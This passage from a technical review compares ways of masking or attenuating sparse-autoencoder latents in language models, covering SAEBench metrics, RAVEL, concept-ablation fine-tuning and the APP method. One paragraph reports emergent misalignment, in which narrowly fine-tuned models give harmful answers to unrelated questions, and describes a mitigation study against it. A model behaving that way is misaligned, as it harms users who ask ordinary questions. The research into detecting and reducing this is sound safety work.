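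Both scores miss much of the damage masking can do. The probe is applied directly to the SAE's output, and a linear probe responds to only one direction. If the SAE loses information in any other direction, the score stays the same, even if the language model needs that information. No later layer runs during the test, so the test doesn't measure fluency.

Without the language-model filter, an untrained, randomly initialised SAE for Gemma 2 2B scored relatively well on TPP. About 9,000 of its latents were active per token, several times the number of dimensions in the activation. A good TPP score alone is therefore weak evidence that the masked latents correspond to concepts.

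### Which SAEs separate attributes best?

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) applied both scores and six other measures to more than 200 SAEs of seven types. The main results come from masking 20 latents in SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The SCR and TPP tests add the reconstruction error back after masking, so neither score counts reconstruction loss as damage.

Matryoshka SAEs separated attributes best at the usual L0 values of 40 to 200. Their training also requires smaller, nested groups of latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, which encourages the SAE to keep broad concepts as well as narrow ones. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations somewhat less accurately than TopK SAEs, so the SAE with the smallest reconstruction error is not necessarily the best for masking.

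As SAEs widened from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, SCR generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs and fell for most other types. The decline persisted when Karvonen and colleagues masked more latents, so it can't be due only to a fixed-size mask covering a smaller share of a wider SAE. They suspect that wider SAEs split and absorb concepts more. SCR and TPP also fell with width in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million latents.

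The scores also depended on sparsity, with SCR tending to be highest at moderate L0 and TPP at L0 above 400. Very low L0 may do worse because an SAE with so few active latents has to represent several concepts with each one. These results may not hold for other models, since the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR did not appear in the much smaller Pythia-160M.

RAVEL, another test in SAEBench, checks whether an edit can change one attribute of something without changing the others. For example, the hook copies some latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. A trained mask selects which latents to copy, and the score averages success at changing the country with success at preserving the other attributes.

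In this test, adding the reconstruction error back often lowered the combined score by about 0.02. It also made the intended change less successful, which suggests that the error at "Paris" still carried some information about France. Karvonen and colleagues therefore left the error out for RAVEL.

### Masking while the model learns

A researcher can also mask the cue during fine-tuning so that the model doesn't learn to rely on it. Later layers cannot learn to use a signal missing from their input, so training has to reduce the loss using other information.

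*Steering Fine Tuning with Targeted Concept Ablation* ablates chosen SAE latents in this way. In one task, the model must pick the pronoun that fits a sentence grammatically, after training on examples where the correct pronoun always matches the gender stereotype of a profession. In the other, the model sees two multiple-choice questions at once and must learn which one to answer. The method produced the intended behaviour in 13 of 17 cases, significantly more than ablating random latents.

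*Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt, 2025) reports that the technique completely removed the gender cue but succeeded in only 10 of 16 versions of the two-question task. Gender may be easier to remove because a few recognisable latents can cover it, whereas the two questions may draw on many of the same latents.

*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* replaces masking with projection. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) tested projection on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method reduced misaligned answers tenfold without hurting performance on the training task. This is strong evidence that removing a concept during training can work, but it does not show that zeroing latents would work as well.

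### Zeroing a latent or turning it down

Fereidouni and colleagues made the most direct comparison of masking with gentler edits. They used Gemma 2 2B with four SAEs and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with one SAE. The models labeled parts of speech, named entities, news topics, emotions and types of encyclopedia article. Each edit was meant to make the model fail on one class, such as sports news, but still label the others correctly.

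The researchers measured selectivity as the drop in accuracy on the target class minus the average drop on the other classes. They calculated the same difference for confidence, their term for the probability the model assigns to its answer. They also measured the rise in perplexity.

Full masking zeroes the latents that fire most strongly on the target class. The other four methods are gentler:

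- **Range masking** zeroes a latent only when its value is typical of the target class.
- **Adaptive dampening** reduces a latent by an amount that depends on how far its value is from the target class's mean.
- **AURA** reduces each latent by a fixed proportion, based on how well that latent distinguishes the target class from the others.
- **APP**, the paper's own method, chooses the reduction for each value separately.

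APP stands for attenuation via posterior probabilities. For a latent with value z, it first estimates the probability that the input belongs to the target class c, treating all classes as equally common:

π(z) = f(z | c) / Σₘ f(z | cₘ)

Here f(z | cₘ) is how often the latent takes values near z on class m, estimated from labelled examples. If z lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the latent's mean on the target class, the new value is

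z′ = (1 − π(z)) z

Outside that range, APP leaves the latent unchanged.

Suppose a latent has values around 10 on sports news, with a standard deviation of 1, and around 4 on three other topics. A value of 10 almost certainly indicates sports, so APP reduces it nearly to zero. A value of 4 is six standard deviations from the sports mean, so APP leaves it at 4. Full masking would set both to zero. If another latent has the same distribution of values on all four topics, π(z) = 1/4 and APP keeps three quarters of its value. APP therefore preserves most of the value of general-purpose latents, which protects the other topics and fluency.

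APP is a method for changing the model's answers and offers little protection against someone who reads the activations. In the example, the edited latent is near 0 on sports and 4 on everything else, so a new probe could recognise sports by the missing activation. Full masking would make the latent's contribution identical on all topics. APP also leaves unusually high values such as 13 unchanged, because they fall outside the range.

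The table shows the results for news topics in Gemma 2 2B. The SAE has about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 93.

| What the method edits | Method | Accuracy selectivity | Confidence selectivity | Perplexity rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Full masking | 0.096 | 0.080 | 16.91 |
| Neurons | APP | 0.347 | 0.266 | 0.39 |
| SAE latents | Full masking | 0.602 | 0.006 | 4.76 |
| SAE latents | AURA | 0.577 | 0.367 | 0.59 |
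| SAE latents | APP | 0.601 | 0.442 | 0.23 |

In the SAE, full masking raised perplexity about 20 times as much as APP did. It also reduced the model's confidence almost as much on the other topics (by 0.428) as on the target (by 0.434). The model still chose the right topic in most cases for the other topics, so the two methods look equally selective by accuracy alone.

This was one of full masking's better results. But across the four Gemma SAEs, full masking had the lowest selectivity of the five methods in 36 of 40 comparisons, and it raised perplexity most in every test on both models. On parts of speech, its accuracy selectivity was zero in all four SAEs. With the SAE in the table, accuracy fell by 67.6 percentage points on both the target and the other classes, which suggests the model could no longer do the task at all. The high overlap between the latents for different parts of speech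 probably contributed.

Using SAE latents instead of neurons improved selectivity when the edit was gentler than full masking. On Gemma, APP was more selective with latents in 38 of 40 comparisons, and AURA in all 40. Full masking was more selective with latents in only 19. However, fully masking latents raised Gemma's perplexity less than masking neurons on every dataset, by 1.7 to 16.3 compared with 10.9 to 23.6.

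On DeepSeek, the perplexity result was reversed. Full masking raised perplexity by 3.1 to 31.0 with SAE latents, but only by 1.4 to 6.9 with neurons. Even APP raised it by 1.3 to 7.1 with latents, compared with less than 0.3 with neurons. The SAE still usually improved selectivity. For encyclopedia articles, for example, it raised APP's accuracy selectivity from 0.155 to 0.651.

Reconstruction error could explain part of the DeepSeek result, but the paper does not specify whether the hook added that error back. On Gemma, APP raised perplexity by as little as 0.075 with an SAE, so either the hook added the error back or the error had very little effect on perplexity there. An unmasked run on DeepSeek would show whether reconstruction error contributed to that model's result.

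Fereidouni and colleagues also don't report how many latents they mask. They give only a cutoff for the most strongly activated latents, 0.2 or 0.3 for Gemma and 0.1 to 0.4 for DeepSeek. They exclude latents that fire on less than a tenth of the target class's examples, which removes many of the rare, specific latents that other studies look for and leaves a less suitable set for full masking.

The comparison puts full masking at a disadvantage because full masking selects latents by how strongly they fire on the target and ignores how they behave on other classes, while AURA and APP use labelled examples of every class. AURA applies one fixed reduction per latent, much as masking does, yet its results are far closer to APP's than to full masking's. This suggests that much of the damage came from choosing latents without regard to the other classes, and less from applying the same reduction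 to every value. Zeroing latents chosen by one of the contrastive scores would test this directly.

All the edits act only at the token for the model's answer, after the last transformer block, where no later layer can restore the concept.

Fereidouni and colleagues also looked for a way to predict selectivity before editing. Their separability score measures how much a latent's values differ between classes, averaged over all latents, with 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely separate ones. On news topics, it was 0.37 for Gemma's neurons and 0.71 for the SAE in the table. Across both models and all datasets, the score's correlation with accuracy selectivity was 0.77 for the gentler methods and 0.66 for full masking. Part of this correlation may reflect the difference between neurons and SAEs, since the analysis pools them.
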